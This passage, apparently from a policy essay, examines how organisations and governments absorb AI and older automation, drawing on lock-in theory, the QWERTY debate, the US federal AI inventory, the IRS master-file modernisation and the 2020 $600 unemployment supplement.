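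The experiment's most important limit is that it studied startups, with a median size of four people. Their founders could change any part of the business without asking a legislature, and they had few old systems to replace. Short-term thinking and divided ownership can hardly have mattered much here, so the remaining obstacle to redesigning first was ignorance of the better design. The experiment suggests that this ignorance takes little to remedy when there are few other obstacles. It doesn't show how much the same workshops would help the head of document checking at a benefits office, who might learn exactly how the office ought to work and still have no power to change it.

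### Older firms and new ones

Evidence from manufacturing suggests that older organisations find AI harder to absorb. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. They found that industrial AI reduced productivity and profits at first and brought gains later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. The early losses were concentrated in older businesses. Firms using AI also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, which suggests they were rearranging production, at some cost.

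This fits the idea that old parts make change expensive. It does not show that the older firms became stuck, though Milgrom and Roberts thought early losses like these could make managers cancel a reform halfway.

New firms can avoid much of this by organising differently from the start. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared American startups built around AI with other startups of the same age in the same industry. The AI firms were 25 per cent smaller, and their shares of managers and of entry-level workers were each about 15 per cent lower, yet investors valued them about as highly as the others. Some of the difference may come from the products they sell, because a firm that builds AI into its product may need fewer people however it is organised. Still, the pattern resembles the adoption of electric motors, when the new layout spread fastest in new buildings.

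Companies that add AI to existing work also change people's jobs, whether or not they plan to. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that the companies mostly used generative AI to address specific problems, such as backlogs of simple tasks and the time beginners take to learn. As a result, professional and technical staff did less of the work themselves and spent more time supervising the AI. This change can make a job more interesting or reduce it to tedious checking, and the study found that companies had considerable choice over which happened.

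### What the lists of government AI can show

The most detailed source on public bodies is the US federal inventory. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, requires agencies outside defence and intelligence to list their uses of AI every year. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the list for 2025 has 3,611 entries, 105 per cent more than the year before. Brookings puts the increase at 69 per cent because it starts from a higher total for 2024.

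Both figures exaggerate the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A NASA spokeswoman said the agency had begun to report research projects it used to leave out, and that its use of AI had not changed much. NASA alone accounts for more than a quarter of the increase on Brookings' figures.

Many of the entries are also plans. A recount in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* finds 1,479 uses that agencies had yet to deploy, 440 pilots, 1,040 in operation and 314 that agencies had retired. The other 338 entries fit none of these categories. Global Government Forum reports 1,818 uses as "deployed or piloted", which appears to include those 338, since it equals the total minus the planned and retired uses. A safer figure for AI in regular use is about 1,040. Only 56 entries,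 at any stage, come under benefits processing.

The inventory does not show how many of these uses replace or speed up a single existing task. On the form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies state what problem the AI should solve, what it produces and who built it, but the form has no question about whether the office changed any of the surrounding work. OMB also defines a use of AI as a "specific scenario", so an agency that redesigned a whole office around AI would still report it as one or more separate scenarios. Because the list would look piecemeal either way, inventories give weaker support to the claim that institutions adopt AI through separate decisions about single tasks.

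Some better evidence comes from the 20 common uses that OMB lets agencies leave out of the detailed count. An agency may report these just once, however many of its offices have them. They include transcribing meetings, sorting email, writing first drafts and ranking help desk requests. Offices did nearly all of these things before AI, and can speed any of them up without changing the rest of their work. The total therefore mostly misses the uses that look most like piecemeal substitution.

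The same is true of general-purpose chatbots. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Presumably each employee then chooses which task to hand over, so the choice is made several levels below the heads of unit who bought the tools in the benefits office.

The inventory has no field for who decided on each use either. Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies, and several who had expanded successful pilots said it was important to have a supervisor who let them experiment. White House directives also helped them justify this work. Most inventory entries omit who developed the AI. Among those that include it, contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the uses in operation, compared with about half of those not yet deployed.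 This suggests that encouragement comes from the top, people somewhere in the middle make the decisions, and contractors do much of the building. A handful of interviews and incomplete data on developers cannot establish this, however.

British figures are older. The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government, surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) and found that 37 per cent had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes each. Adoption has almost certainly grown since, and a count of purposes has the same weakness as the American list.

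OMB could fix much of this by also asking on its form which other steps the office changed when it introduced the AI, and who approved it. Until it does, anyone who wants to know whether an agency has reorganised its work will have to investigate the agency directly.

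## When does automation make a bad arrangement hard to undo?

The benefits office in the earlier example turned down a good redesign because automation had quadrupled the cost of changing over, but that increase was an assumption. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether organizations often get stuck like this in real life, mostly using typewriters as their example. Political scientists have asked whether governments get stuck more easily than firms do.

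### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) contains the best-known model of lock-in. An early version appeared in his *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

Suppose several hundred county welfare offices have to choose between two computer systems, A and B. Each office chooses when its old system wears out, and then keeps what it chose. Half the offices prefer A and half prefer B. Both systems also become more useful as more offices adopt them, because the suppliers learn from experience and fix faults. For an office that prefers B, the two systems are worth:

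- A: a + s × (number of earlier adopters of A)
- B: b + s × (number of earlier adopters of B)

Here b is greater than a, and s is the benefit from each earlier adopter. The office will choose A anyway if A's lead in adopters is greater than (b − a)/s. If b − a is 4 and s is 0.5, A's lead must exceed 8. Once A is 9 ahead, even offices that prefer B choose A, so the lead keeps growing and nobody chooses B again.

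Until that happens, the lead moves up or down by one depending on which kind of office happens to choose next. If the offices that prefer A have the same preference gap, the first system to get 9 ahead wins. The lead follows a random walk, so it takes an average of 81 choices for one system to take over. A's chance of winning starts at 50 per cent, but rises to 67 per cent if it gets 3 ahead and 83 per cent if it gets 6 ahead. A few offices whose old systems happened to break down early can therefore affect the outcome more than the hundreds that choose later.

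Preferences still affect the outcome. If A's supporters had a preference gap of 13, they would keep choosing A until B was 27 ahead, and A would win three times in four. But if earlier adopters brought no benefit, each office would choose the system it preferred. Each system would end up with about half the offices, and the order of the choices would make no difference.

Once a system has won, small incentives don't change which system offices choose. When A is 50 adopters ahead, an office that prefers B still gets 21 more from A (50 × 0.5, less 4), so a subsidy of 5 for choosing B wouldn't change its choice. Arthur also shows that the winner need not be the better system, since a better system that starts slowly may never get the adopters it needs to improve.

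The model makes strong assumptions. Offices have to choose without waiting to see what others do, and nobody owns either system, so nobody can cut its price to win early customers. Each new adopter also makes a system more useful, no matter how many adopters it already has. Arthur points out that if this benefit levels off, both systems can survive. This matters for AI tools, because a vendor with forty customers may learn very little from the forty-first.

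### The typewriter keyboard

The usual real-life example is the QWERTY keyboard. As David (1985) recounts in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes spent about six years rearranging the letters on his typewriter because the metal bars that printed them kept jamming. The gun manufacturer Remington began making the machine in 1873. By the 1890s engineers had found ways to avoid the jamming, and some successful typewriters had the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70 per cent of English words, in the main row. But their makers began offering QWERTY within a few years.

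David's explanation is that typists had learned to touch-type on Remingtons. Offices wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while putting a different keyboard on a typewriter was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David remarks that this system of manufacturers, offices, typists and typing schools was "nobody's design".

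He also claimed that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. His main evidence was US Navy experiments from the 1940s with August Dvorak's rival layout, which supposedly showed that retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and again in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). They found a copy of the Navy study at the headquarters of a group that promotes Dvorak's keyboard. Fourteen typists had retrained on Dvorak and gone from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 had taken extra training on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four, which hid much of the QWERTY group's progress.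 Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard, and a later researcher reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists switching to Dvorak needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. When they continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, the QWERTY typists improved faster. The groups were small, but the test matches the decision employers face about whether to retrain existing staff.

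QWERTY also did its original job very well, which was to keep typewriters from jamming when a typist quickly struck two letters whose bars were next to each other. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often such pairs would occur in typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington, and found 158 with QWERTY, 5,099 with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 with an alphabetical one.

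The QWERTY keyboard layout is a clear case of path dependence, because we still use it although it solved a problem we no longer have. There is little evidence that it does much harm. Many odd-looking procedures in a benefits office could also have outlived their purpose without doing much harm, so a claim that one is harmful needs separate evidence.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis went on to ask what would count as a harmful case. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence:

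- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but it does no harm.
- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out badly and is costly to reverse, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- **Third-degree:** people end up with a worse arrangement even though somebody knew of a better one and had a feasible way to reach it.

They regard only third-degree path dependence as inefficient. Their test is whether the outcome was "remediable", and they count the cost of reaching agreement against a remedy like any other cost.

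Liebowitz and Margolis also think third-degree cases are rare in markets, because anyone who knows about a better option can usually profit from it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B would be better for everyone once more than 30 people had adopted it. Arthur expects everybody to choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B should win if A and B have owners who expect 100 adopters, because B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting the early ones, and A's owner only 1,450.

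By this test, the benefits office makes no mistake when it refuses to redesign after automating, because by then the redesign costs more than it is worth. The office may have made a mistake earlier, by automating before it redesigned, but only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that the redesign would work.

The test is too easy to pass when applied strictly. If every obstacle counts against changing an arrangement, almost any arrangement that survives will pass, including one that survives because two departments refuse to speak to each other. But the test does require a critic to say what the better arrangement was, who could have brought it about, and when.

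Automation is most likely to involve a real mistake when an agency buys an AI tool without securing the right to take its data out in a usable form. That right would probably have been cheap to secure when the agency signed the contract. Governments have had decades of trouble with old computer systems, so an agency buying today can't plausibly say that nobody knew suppliers could become hard to leave. It can keep the cost of changing down even if it has no idea what a better office would look like in ten years.

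### Why governments correct themselves less easily

The evidence against harmful lock-in is mainly about markets. In *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for harmful lock-in in markets, but add that "In nonmarket contexts less is known".

The political scientist Paul Pierson thinks governments are much worse placed. Pierson (2000) agrees that investors will sometimes accept early losses for a better technology, because patents and share ownership let them collect the later gains. A better benefits office can't be patented, so whoever bears the early losses of creating one can't collect the later gains that way.

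Government agencies also face weaker competition, as the benefits office did, so a badly organised agency can continue for a long time. Its poor organisation may also be hard to detect, because a government has many aims and no single measure of success like a firm's profits, and a decision's effects may take years to appear. Even when officials notice a problem, they may not know which part of the system is causing it.

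Politicians also have reasons to leave known problems alone. Most of the burden of switching comes early, while the benefits come later and often go to somebody else. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who declined in the 1980s to use political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

People often design political institutions to be hard to change. A party that expects to lose power may protect its programme by writing detailed rules that its opponents can't easily undo, even if those rules also constrain the party itself.

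Governments have one advantage over markets, Pierson acknowledges in a footnote, because they can order everyone to switch at the same time, as Britain did when it moved to metric units. He thinks this works best when coordination is the main problem and the switch is fairly easy. In the benefits office, a government could probably order every unit to use the same list of codes, but getting them all to adopt a new way of working would be much harder.

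Pierson gives good reasons to expect political mistakes to last longer than commercial ones. He doesn't measure how much longer, and a weak correction may still be enough to fix a small mistake.

### Locked-in institutions still change

Institutions that look immovable can change a great deal over time. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), give the example of Britain's House of Lords. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it and had several chances during the twentieth century. Instead, governments of different parties cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958, and later removed most of those who had inherited their seats. The chamber, once made up of hereditary aristocrats, became a notable defender of civil liberties.

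Mahoney and Thelen describe several ways this kind of change happens. In layering, people add new rules on top of the old ones. In drift, the rules stay the same, but their effects change because circumstances change. In conversion, people use existing rules for a new purpose.

All of these could happen in the benefits office. Adding a fast track for simple claims without changing the ordinary process would be layering. If the legislature kept an earnings limit at the same dollar amount while wages rose, fewer people would qualify each year, which would be drift. If staff began using the fraud tool, which was meant to stop payments, to speed them up by finding claims that were safe to pay at once, that would be conversion.

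Mahoney and Thelen report that important strands of research treat true lock-in as rare. They also argue that those who benefit from an arrangement have to keep defending it for it to stay stable. These points are a serious objection to the view that a locked-in institution must stay as it is.

But gradual change is not always an improvement. Piecemeal substitution is largely a form of layering, since each purchase adds a tool and leaves the rest of the office unchanged. An office could change every year for twenty years without anyone reconsidering whether it needs a document check.

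### When other parts rely on a tool's quirks

Arthur's model describes many users who each make one choice. An office that automates itself is one system with many parts, so if it gets stuck, it will probably get stuck in other ways. For example, the other parts might come to rely on a new tool's quirks.

The eligibility tool, for example, learns from claims that use the chatbot's nine codes for leaving a job. Someone in the payment office notices that code 7 usually means the claimant received severance pay, and starts using it to choose which payments to check. Nobody intended code 7 to mean that. If intake later splits it into two more accurate codes, the payment office will start missing errors, and it may take months to find out why.

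AI adds another difficulty. A tool trained on ten years of decisions has learned from the rules and evidence that applied in those years. When the office introduces a new process, it has no decisions made under that process to train the tool on. Fitting the tool more closely to the old arrangement may make it less useful in the new one.

The best evidence for this mechanism in the older literature is that typewriter manufacturers gave in to typists' habits. It isn't strong evidence of harm, because QWERTY seems only slightly worse than the alternatives. AT&T's letters on the telephone dial also suggest that organisations can often work around a quirk.

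AI itself might weaken the mechanism. A language model that can read claimants' own words could sort their claims into nine codes for one unit and twelve for another. A tool that works from the written rules, instead of copying past decisions, could also apply new rules immediately. But if software quietly translates between units that no longer agree, the office will run smoothly and nobody will learn which parts depend on which, something a redesigner would still need to know.

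### More parts, more connections

The number of possible connections between the parts of a system grows faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts can have up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs that depend on each other, so five parts can have 10 connections and 20 parts can have 190.

Even a modest change is harder in a system with more parts. A redesigner who changes two parts of a five-part system has to check up to 7 connections between parts. In a 20-part system, changing two parts means checking up to 37.

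These are upper limits, and well-organised systems stay far below them. If 20 parts all exchange data through one shared format, there are only 20 connections, and a new part adds one more. Whether automation creates a tangle of connections depends on how the office connects its tools as well as how many it buys. Replacing a clerk with a tool need not add any connections, and might remove a few if the clerk used to contact everyone directly.

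The FBI analysts who reformat data by hand between AI systems show an early stage of this. This tedious work keeps the systems fairly separate, because a person can adjust when one system's output changes. If the bureau writes software to transfer the data automatically, it will save the analysts time but create connections that break more easily.

Rules can form connections too. Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, gives examples in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). A federal security law offers about 300 possible safeguards so that software teams can choose the relevant ones, but cautious officials routinely insist on all of them, which can add months or years to a project. Requirements also interfere with one another. When the government told agencies to study whether their programmes treated people fairly, 21 of 25 reported serious problems with the data,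 which Pahlka attributes largely to older laws that protect privacy and limit paperwork.

Her examples support the idea that separate, reasonable requirements can combine badly. Most involve rules that predate AI, and they don't show that buying AI tools causes the same problem. She does worry that agencies will turn new rules about AI into another layer of these requirements. Agencies could avoid much of this by agreeing on shared formats before they buy, but that requires someone with authority over all the units.

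### Suppliers and staff with something to lose

Every new tool gives somebody a reason to defend it. The vendor wants to renew the contract, staff may have built their careers on using the tool, and the manager who bought it will be reluctant to call it a mistake.

The political scientist Steven Teles described an older version of this in *Kludgeocracy in America* (2013). A kludge is a clumsy fix that works for the time being, and Teles argued that American government consists largely of such fixes piled on top of one another. They last partly because complicated programmes support an industry of contractors and consultants, who have an interest in keeping them complicated.

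Having five vendors doesn't necessarily protect the benefits office. *When Frontiers Do Not Convert* (Bellanca, 2026) points out that a market with several suppliers can still be closed in practice if they all depend on the same privately owned standard. The paper's model also allows for a feedback in which a closed system raises the cost of switching and so attracts more projects. The model is theoretical, and no one has yet measured how strong this feedback is in real agencies.

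Automation also removes people who might have opposed a redesign. If one software licence replaces 80 clerks who check documents, a vendor and a manager are left to defend the check, instead of 80 people and perhaps a union. But a single company with a large contract often finds it easier to organise than 80 people with modest salaries do, so the net effect is uncertain and probably differs between agencies.

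The most important factor is how hard it is to leave a vendor. A vendor has little power to keep a customer if the contract is short, the data is portable and a competitor's tool can do the same job within a month. If AI makes tools more interchangeable, vendor lock-in should weaken considerably.

### When relief removes the pressure for reform

Unlike the others, the last mechanism can reduce demand for a redesign without making it more expensive. When a process is painful, people demand its abolition. If automation removes most of the pain, they may stop asking, even though abolishing the process would still be better.

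The management writer Michael Hammer made a similar argument about computers in *Reengineering Work* (1990), saying that companies were using them to speed up processes they should have scrapped. His best example is Ford, which employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers. Managers expected new computer systems to reduce that number by about 20 per cent. Then they learned that Mazda, a smaller company, did the same job with five people. Ford, which might otherwise have been satisfied with the 20 per cent cut, redesigned the process so that it no longer needed invoices and reduced the staff by 75 per cent.

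American health insurance may be going through something similar now. Insurers often require prior authorisation, so a doctor must get their approval before giving a treatment. The doctor's staff send a request with supporting records, the insurer reviews it, and the doctor or patient can appeal against a refusal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in 2025 that the private plans in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, made nearly 50 million of these decisions in 2023. They refused 6.4 per cent of requests. Patients and doctors appealed against only 11.7 per cent of the refusals, but the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those appealed.

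Insurers now use AI to review requests for treatment approval, while doctors and patients use it to write requests and appeals. Each purchase makes sense given what the other side is doing. But much of the resulting correspondence is written by one machine and read by another, and neither side's tool addresses whether the treatment needed approval in the first place.

Automation could also make prior authorisation more common. Suppose a review costs an insurer $20 and saves an average of $15 on a particular treatment. The insurer has no reason to require it. If AI cuts the cost of a review to $2, requiring it becomes profitable. Similar reasoning may be behind a federal trial that began in six states in January 2026. Traditional Medicare had seldom required prior authorisation, but in the trial, technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. Clinicians must still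 make any decision to refuse. The government pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a financial interest in the trial continuing.

Automation might instead undermine prior authorisation. On KFF's figures, insurers reversed only about one refusal in ten, mainly because so few people appealed. If AI made appealing almost effortless and everyone appealed, insurers might have to reverse far more refusals, though probably a smaller share than the 81.7 per cent of appeals that succeeded in KFF's figures, since people presumably appeal their strongest cases now. Refusing would then save insurers much less money, and they might decide that some treatments were no longer worth reviewing.

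Pressure for reform also appears to survive. In June 2025 dozens of insurers promised to require prior authorisation for fewer treatments from 2026, and to give at least 80 per cent of electronic approvals immediately by 2027. Immediate approvals would make people mind the process less without shrinking it, so if insurers keep only that promise, it would be fairly good evidence that making a bad process more bearable can protect it from reform.

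A patient who gets approval in a minute is still much better off than one who waits a week, and it would be cruel to keep a process painful in the hope that somebody will eventually abolish it. Lower switching costs and more adaptable software would make a redesign easier, but they would do little about this mechanism because they wouldn't give anyone a reason to ask for a redesign. A legislature could supply a reason by requiring insurers to justify each treatment on their list every few years, even if nobody complained.

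## What do old government computer systems show?

Nobody knows how hard today's AI tools will be to replace in 40 years, but the closest thing to a long record comes from an earlier wave of automation. From the 1960s onwards, government agencies computerized one office task after another, such as keeping accounts, calculating payments and printing notices. Later they built websites, fraud checks and case-tracking software on top of these programs. Many of the early programs still run, and agencies have spent decades trying to replace them.

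### The eleven worst federal systems

The broadest recent review is *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO asked 24 major agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to replace, which produced a list of 69. It scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, running costs and security risks, and picked the 11 with the worst scores. Those 11 were between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight relied on outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses.

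GAO considers a replacement plan complete if it sets dates, describes the work and explains what will happen to the old system. Three of the 11 systems had a complete plan, six had an incomplete one and two had none. Agencies had already begun replacing seven of the eight systems that lacked a complete plan. GAO had made a similar list of 10 systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished replacing three of them. Four of the other seven were also on the new list.

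GAO suggested that Congress require these plans, because the White House budget office had gone nearly a decade without acting on similar advice. Congress had not done so by February 2026. Only three of the 11 systems had full timetables that ended before 2029, the earliest in September 2026.

These figures describe the hardest cases. Agencies nominated their own worst systems, and GAO chose the worst of those. The list also excluded systems that agencies had already replaced. As GAO's Kevin Walsh said in the podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), "if they were already done, they wouldn't be on the list". This replacement rate, three of ten systems in under six years, is therefore a poor guide to how often agencies get stuck with old systems.

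State unemployment offices are a fairer sample, because all of them once paid benefits using COBOL, a programming language from 1959. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, Navarrete (2026) counts 22 states that had moved to something newer by 2020. Replacing COBOL was slow but not rare, though more than half the states had not managed it.

### A file that the whole tax agency depends on

The best documented American case is the Individual Master File, in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individuals' tax accounts. It dates from the 1960s. Staff at ten service centres put the information from paper returns onto magnetic tape and sent the tapes to a national computer centre, which updated the accounts.

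The IRS reviewed its whole organisation when it computerised, as the telephone historians Feigenbaum and Gross noted, so the master file did not begin as a piecemeal substitution. Tax Notes' *The Modernization Program That Would Not Die* (2025) describes how different parts of the agency later developed separate systems for their own work. GAO found in 1987 that the IRS had never integrated these "because of the design constraints of the master file processing system", so employees saw account data that differed in format and content depending on which system they used. This complicates the case against piecemeal automation, because the master file that stood in the way of a redesign in the 1980s was the product of a redesign 20 years earlier.

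GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) reports that virtually all the agency's systems and processes use the file's output, directly or indirectly, and the agency collects more than $4.9 trillion a year. An IRS privacy assessment (2026) lists more than 35 connections between the file and other systems and organisations, including the Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration. The file still updates accounts in batches overnight. When it failed on the filing deadline in 2018, taxpayers could not file or pay online.

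### Two attempts to replace it

The IRS first tried to redesign its computer systems in 1982, on a budget of $83.6 million. Tax Notes recounts that leaders came and went, staff disagreed about the approach, and the agency kept changing its plan. From 1986 to 1995 the IRS spent $2.5 billion on modernisation, and by then it expected the total to reach $8 billion. A national commission concluded in 1997 that the effort had failed because the IRS had no consistent long-term strategy.

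The agency then started again with the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), meant to replace the master file directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program* (2024), officials expected CADE to cost $66 million and be ready by late 2001. They stopped work on it in 2009 after years of delays and overspending.

Its successor, CADE 2, was supposed to complete two of its three phases by January 2014, but finished only the first. GAO found that the target date for CADE 2 to take over selected functions of the master file had slipped nine years, from 2014 to 2023. By September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion replacing the file and planned to finish in fiscal year 2028.

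Part of the difficulty was moving the old program into a modern language. The file contained about 200,000 lines of assembly code, which gives a computer very detailed instructions and is hard for people to read. An IRS manager, Jian Wang, invented a way to convert it automatically into Java, a common modern language, and said 15 people could finish the job in two years. The IRS patented the method but did not use it. Darrell White, who ran CADE 2, told Federal News Network that the converted program would have worked, but that an ordinary Java programmer could not have understood it. Some of the agency's staff could still maintain the assembly code, but nobody could have maintained the Java version.

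The IRS instead had teams, including retired employees who came back as contractors, go through the old program block by block and write down the rules it followed. Java programmers then built new software from those rules. This was much slower, but the agency could change the new software later.

### The tests of 2024 and the pause of 2025

The first large piece of CADE 2 to near completion was a new processing engine, which the IRS had begun in 2016. It replaced the two most complicated programs in the file, which post transactions to taxpayers' accounts and settle them. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, describes how staff tested the engine by running the old and new programs on the same data and comparing the results, which had to match. Some of the mismatches came from faults in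 the old file. The engine also took 4.6 hours to do a job that it had to finish in three, until the team gave it more computing capacity.

The IRS planned to run both systems side by side from April 2024 and switch over in January 2025. Before this parallel run could start, the engine had to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect. In August 2023 the team realised it would probably miss this target, and the agency's chief information officer agreed that it could start anyway and fix defects as it went. TIGTA criticised the IRS for then marking the risk as closed in its reports to Congress, even though the defects remained. TIGTA also tried to find out which other projects depended on the engine being ready on time, but could not, because the agency's strategic plan did not list them.

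In autumn 2024 the IRS postponed the switch until the following summer. The side-by-side test would not have covered the busiest part of a filing season, so the engine would have first handled that load in live use. The commissioner, Danny Werfel, said in Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* that a failed launch would have drawn staff away from the agency's other modernisation projects. Paying up to $70 million for a six-month delay was probably reasonable, given that the alternative was to risk tens of millions of people's refunds.

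A new administration took office before the summer. TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025) records that the IRS technology department lost 450 employees in February 2025 and put 48 senior staff on leave in March. That month the IRS also closed its transformation office and paused its modernisation programmes. By June it had drafted nine new initiatives to replace the 23 programmes. MeriTalk reports that the technology department lost 31 per cent of its staff over the year.

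The new engine went live anyway. The IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* says it has run consistently since mid-2025, roughly when the agency had promised after the postponement. Programmers have also converted several of the steps that prepare transactions for the file, and used AI tools to improve the new code. They have not yet converted other parts of the file. The government shutdown in October and November 2025 delayed key modernisation work again, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), but the 2026 filing season went fairly smoothly. FedScoop reports that backlogs grew because the agency was short of staff and introduced new processing technology late.

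The IRS has replaced the most difficult part of the file while still collecting taxes every year. But the new engine's results had to match the old ones, so this was mostly a careful substitution of one part. The IRS has yet to make the larger change, from overnight batches to accounts that update in real time.

### Why has it taken more than 40 years?

Sam Corcos, whom the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency sent to the Treasury, thought the delay had little to do with the technology. He said in March 2025 that banks had moved similar systems in a few years for perhaps a few hundred million dollars, and added, "It doesn't take a lot, just somebody who cares." He has a point about the technology, since the engine took about nine years to finish and nobody found that the job was impossible. But fewer outside bodies can interfere with a bank's project, and few banks have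 as many other organisations relying on one file.

Each step is slow because dozens of other systems depend on the file, and an error can spread to them. The IRS also prefers not to switch systems during a filing season, so a team that is a few weeks late in January may have to wait until summer. Congress changes tax law almost every year, and the agency has to write those changes into the old program while it builds the new one, so the programmers are copying a program that keeps changing.

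Congress has funded the IRS's main modernisation programme erratically, with $406 million in 2002, $203 million in 2005, $330 million in 2012 and $110 million in 2018. The problem continued even after Congress provided $4.8 billion in 2022 to spend over about nine years. Congress later took back more than half of the wider $79.4 billion package for the IRS. GAO says the cuts did not apply to the modernisation money, but they still affected it. Bloomberg Government's *Chronic IRS Underfunding Makes Modernization Nearly Impossible* describes how the agency used funds meant for upgrades, including $1.3 billion for modernisation, to pay staff and keep essential systems running. The IRS had earlier suspended two projects needed to retire the master file and moved $400 million to clearing a backlog of paper returns and letters.

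The agency was not always short of money, though. In fiscal year 2024, it spent only $267 million of the $338 million it had planned to spend on replacing the master file, partly because of contract changes and unfilled jobs.

Staff turnover and changes of leadership did the most visible damage in the 1980s and in 2025, and they also made the other problems worse. Some of the swings in funding reflected Congress's doubts about whether the IRS could manage large projects. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the agency, argued that yearly funding caused many of the interruptions and overruns behind those doubts. Because the causes reinforced one another, one case is not enough to tell how much of the delay each explains.

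From 2022 to early 2025, the IRS came fairly close to being able to redesign itself. It had money for several years, an office whose job was to change the whole agency, and enough people who could still read the old code. But Congress and the president could take any of these away, and within three years they had taken away the office and many of the people. This is evidence that authority over a redesign can be temporary, which matters a good deal when the work takes ten years.

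### The $600 supplement

A computer system that is hard to change may also limit what lawmakers can enact. A clear American example is from March 2020, when Congress wanted to support millions of people who had lost their jobs in the pandemic.

State unemployment benefits usually replace about half of a person's former wage, up to a maximum. Many lawmakers wanted to raise benefits to about what each person used to earn. But this would have required a different supplement for each claimant, and states said they could not program their systems to do that quickly. Congress instead gave every claimant an extra $600 a week, because that amount plus the average state benefit roughly equaled the average wage.

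A flat payment can be right on average and wrong for most people. This table uses an imaginary state that replaces half of wages up to $500 a week:

| Former weekly wage | State benefit | Benefit plus $600 | Share of former wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | $800 | 200% |
| $800 | $400 | $1,000 | 125% |
| $1,600 | $500 | $1,100 | 69% |

Researchers at the University of Chicago estimated that 68 per cent of eligible unemployed workers would receive more than they had earned in their jobs. That estimate became one of the main arguments against renewing the supplement.

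There is good evidence that computers influenced the decision, because people on both sides of a bitter argument said so. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020) recalls that 47 Republicans voted to cap benefits at a person's former earnings, but that states said they would need six to eight months to set this up. Navarrete heard much the same from an adviser to Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House. States had faced similar difficulties before. Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) notes that many had needed separate payment systems just to add $25 a week in 2009.

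The estimates varied, however. When the White House proposed tailored payments again in July, the association of state agencies told Congress that most states would need 8 to 20 weeks, according to GBH's *State Unemployment Agencies Could Take Months To Adapt To WH Proposal* (2020). Bloomberg Law's *State Unemployment Officials Unite Against Wage-Replacement Plan* gives the association's figure as 4 to 12 weeks or more. Old software was only part of the obstacle, since the Labor Department warned that states would also struggle to get the information needed to calculate each payment. The objections were also politically convenient for Democrats, who wanted to keep the $600.

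Even on the longest estimate, states that started work in late March could have finished by the end of November. Congress did not ask them to start, and the next supplement, which lasted until summer 2021, was a flat $300. The states may have had no programmers to spare while claims were still so high, but by 2021 old computers can't have been the whole explanation.

Navarrete also compared card spending in states that still used COBOL with spending in states that did not. He found that between March and December 2020, spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states. The share of claims delayed by over 70 days also rose by 2.1 points more in those states. The COBOL states were more likely to be Democratic and were more cautious about the virus, which could explain some of the gap in spending. Navarrete tried to account for this by controlling for how each state voted in 2016.

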